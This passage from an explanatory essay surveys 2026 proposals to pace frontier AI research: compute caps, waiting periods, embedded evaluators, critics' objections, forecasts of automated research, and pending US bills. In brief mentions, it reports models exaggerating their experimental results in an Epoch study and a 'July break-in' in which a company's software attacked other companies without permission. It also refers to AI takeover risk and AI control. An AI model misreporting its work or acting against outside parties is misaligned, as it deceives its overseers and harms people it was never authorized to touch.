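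The estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies apply them throughout, and all four estimates are very uncertain. The figure for the cap is plausible. Cutting this research's share of computing power from 64 percent to 15 percent reduces the computing available for it by a factor of about 4.3. If a company's total computing power triples every year, the capped share will match the old amount after about 16 months. A cap fixed as a percentage therefore delays progress once rather than slowing it permanently. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

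Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that promotes innovation, described pacing as a change in what companies work on. Writing in the newsletter Noahpinion, they proposed first identifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be severely dangerous and setting thresholds for them. If AI crossed those thresholds, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power to deployment and defence. Deployment would mean spreading existing AI through the economy, including specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Defence would include improving control of AI systems and using AI to repair vulnerable software.

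This is close to the change in the order of inventions that Bostrom and Buterin recommended. Fist and Khan think it could produce more invention in other fields than a race to automate AI research would. They contrast it with the proposed ban on new data centres, which would hold back every use of AI. For now, they want the government to learn more about automated research and develop ways to verify agreements, which would do little harm if the risks turned out to be small.

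They also want to extend America's lead in AI, to give its government more time to manage the danger. A reader objected that this could mean speeding up the research they might later have to slow. Restricting chip exports would extend the lead without that contradiction, but Lee pointed out that it would make Chinese cooperation less likely.

### Thierer's Hayekian objection

Adam Thierer, who had opposed a global AI regulator in 2023, replied to the new proposals in a September 2026 City Journal essay, *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*. He compared them to the central planning that Hayek fought, which treated society as a mathematical problem that experts could solve. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek called this belief the "pretence of knowledge" and warned that people who try to control society may destroy a civilization that nobody designed.

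Thierer applies this to alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human goals and values. People disagree about values, so he asks, "Aligned with whose values? Imposed by whose authority?" He fears that alignment will become a pretext for political control. His examples of such control include worldwide moratoria, compulsory "kill switches", the nationalization of leading laboratories and a licensing agency like the one for medicines. He also counts more than 1,800 AI bills in the American states.

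Thierer's question is a strong objection to letting one authority decide which opinions an AI may express, but a much weaker objection to preventing a repeat of the July break-in. Neither liberals nor conservatives want a company's software to attack other companies without permission, and slowing research on such systems doesn't require anyone to plan the rest of the economy.

The knowledge problem is more serious for the details of pacing. Nobody knows whether the right cap is 15 percent or 30, and Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely. For example, an experiment meant to make a model more honest may also make it more useful. Larsen and Dean would count such work under the cap, which could discourage the safety research they want. Embedded evaluators fit Hayek's argument better, because they see local facts that a distant agency would miss.

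Thierer's followers also have to consider the concentration of power within companies. Fist and Khan note that AI companies already use their best models privately for weeks or months before release. If automated research greatly sped up progress, the gap between those models and publicly available ones could become enormous. This is the gap that Verdon fears most. A slowdown that also spread existing systems more widely would narrow it.

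### Would a pause end in an AI winter?

"AI winter" is the name for a period when investors and governments lose interest in AI and progress stalls, as happened in the 1970s and late 1980s. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post from 30 November, argued that a pause would probably cause another:

1. Progress in AI comes mainly from more computing power, which comes from better chips and from greater investment.
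2. Better chips arrive steadily over the long run, but investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets.
3. AI's recent progress looks exponential, but not once one allows for the growth in investment.
4. A pause would break the momentum, and frightened investors would be hard to win back.
5. Only the slow improvement of chips would then remain.

The post concludes that people should go ahead now despite the danger, because never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Its argument adds an economic explanation to the dynamist fear that a temporary halt would become permanent.

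The mechanism is plausible, but it leads to a long delay instead of a permanent stop. Suppose superintelligence needs 100 times today's computing power. If computing power triples every year, developers will have enough in about four years. If an AI winter slows growth to a doubling every two years, they will have enough in about 13, a delay of nine years. Under Bostrom's formula, a wait of about that length is optimal even for people now alive, assuming the danger starts at 20 percent, death rates are realistic and safety research continues. A better objection to causing a winter is that it might interrupt the safety research too.

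The argument also assumes that companies stop work and have nothing new to sell. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a milder pause in which one company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals do not follow. In Larsen and Dean's example, their proposal would raise the share of computing that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent, so revenue might even grow. Some investors would still leave, since much of what they are paying for is the hope of far more capable systems.

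Katja Grace, whose 2022 essay described the long American ban on strep A vaccine trials, thinks people worry far too much about excessive regulation. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She counts badly designed rules as part of the smaller harm because they usually cause unintended slowing. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let others put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She also doubts that a halt would last extremely long, since people are unlikely to forget such a useful technology.

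The vaccine ban shows that a halt can last for decades. But few companies stood to make a fortune from the vaccine, while AI companies have enormous sums at stake and would press constantly for permission to resume. Her argument is less convincing about badly designed rules. A law that stopped careful developers but not careless ones could increase the danger as well as delay the benefits.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a different worry, that the AI industry would regulate itself. Karpf agreed with Amodei that competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A limit that slowed every company equally would help keep Anthropic in front. This is the alliance of sincere reformers and profiteers that Andreessen warned about in 2023, but unlike Andreessen, Karpf concluded that governments should regulate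 the companies more firmly.

### Accelerationists who support pacing

Dean Ball, who had warned against early regulation and by then worked for OpenAI, signed the July letter. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. This is consistent with his earlier position, since preparing a tool does not commit anyone to using it. A dynamist might reply that once governments have the tool, they will be tempted to use it, as Hanson would expect.

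Another OpenAI employee, who writes as viemccoy, posted a message to accelerationist followers supporting coordination for now but promising to oppose an endless pause and a "bureaucratic hell" of conditions that nobody could meet. Both signatories work for OpenAI, which had endorsed the letter, so their support is somewhat weaker evidence of a change of mind, though about 97 percent of their colleagues did not sign.

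The consultant and writer Venkatesh Rao published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) with the line "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The line adapts a military saying that careful movement is quicker because it avoids mistakes. AI has a political version of this problem. Fist and Khan expect that frightened politicians might pass harsh, badly designed laws if automated research began to look dangerous. Germany, for example, closed eight reactors after an accident in Japan.

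Suppose pacing delays AI by one year, while a serious accident would lead governments to ban further development for ten years. Someone who only wants AI as soon as possible should accept pacing if it lowers the chance of such an accident by more than 10 percentage points. Nobody knows whether pacing would lower it that much, but the calculation does not depend on extinction or future generations, so an accelerationist can accept it without adopting the goal of minimizing risk.

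### How close is automated research?

Much of the dispute depends on how soon AI could do AI research without people. Fist and Khan cite a finding by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that the length of the engineering tasks models can complete was doubling about every seven months. In a simple forecast, METR projected that AI would do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. In an Anthropic experiment, the company's models achieved a 97 percent improvement on an open problem in AI safety in five to seven days, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers in a similar time.

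The research group Epoch AI reported weaker results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. The group asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models also exaggerated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

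The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can be very good at working through a given problem and still be poor at finding new general methods. Epoch's results are strong evidence that those two models could not replace human researchers, but much weaker evidence about 2028, the year by which Altman hopes to have a fully automated researcher. The models' exaggeration also matters for safety, since people would have to rely on AI reports if AI did most of the research.

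It is also unclear whether AI progress has sped up as much as Amodei says. Fist and Khan note that Anthropic's figures suggested a new, faster trend, while Epoch's general measure of AI abilities showed no recent acceleration as of August. If wolajacy is right that investment explains most of the progress, recursive self-improvement has hardly begun. A pause would then be less urgent and would do more economic damage for each month gained.

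Forecasters disagreed just as widely in November. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. AI's rapid advances in mathematics were a major reason. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

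The measures differ in how much they depend on these dates. A 15 percent cap that began in January 2027 would be well timed if Patel is right, but if full automation is more than a decade away, it would hold back useful models long before the danger arrived. A waiting period would do much less harm in that case, because it has little effect until new models greatly speed up research. The letter's request makes sense on either forecast, since even Erdil's 20 percent is a high enough chance to justify working out how to verify an agreement.

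### Targeted and general measures in Congress

Embedded evaluators and audited reports on computing are the most clearly targeted of these proposals, because they leave companies free to continue any research. The waiting period also meets most of the five conditions for a targeted restraint. It addresses one danger, applies at a point that a few companies control, and leaves other uses of a new model alone. Its weakest point is Amodei's suggestion that an agency could lengthen the wait "substantially". The extension would need a clear limit to satisfy critics of lasting central powers.

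The cap on computing is only partly targeted, since more capable models would have helped doctors and engineers as well as AI researchers. Lifland and colleagues would go further by pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking a deal with China. That measure, like a ban on new data centres, is aimed at a specific danger but restricts a general-purpose technology.

Members of Congress had put forward three major bills by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in force, so states could still try different rules.

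| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Lets the regulator test models and block dangerous ones, but sets no binding safety standards for developers to meet |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for AI's unintended actions against others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

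Schiff's bill most resembles the licences that dynamists oppose. Approval before release is also a poor way to control recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem more directly and comes closest to Amodei's plan, but it leaves the government to decide what pace is too fast.

None of the three is law, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months after the date by which Altman hopes to have automated AI research.
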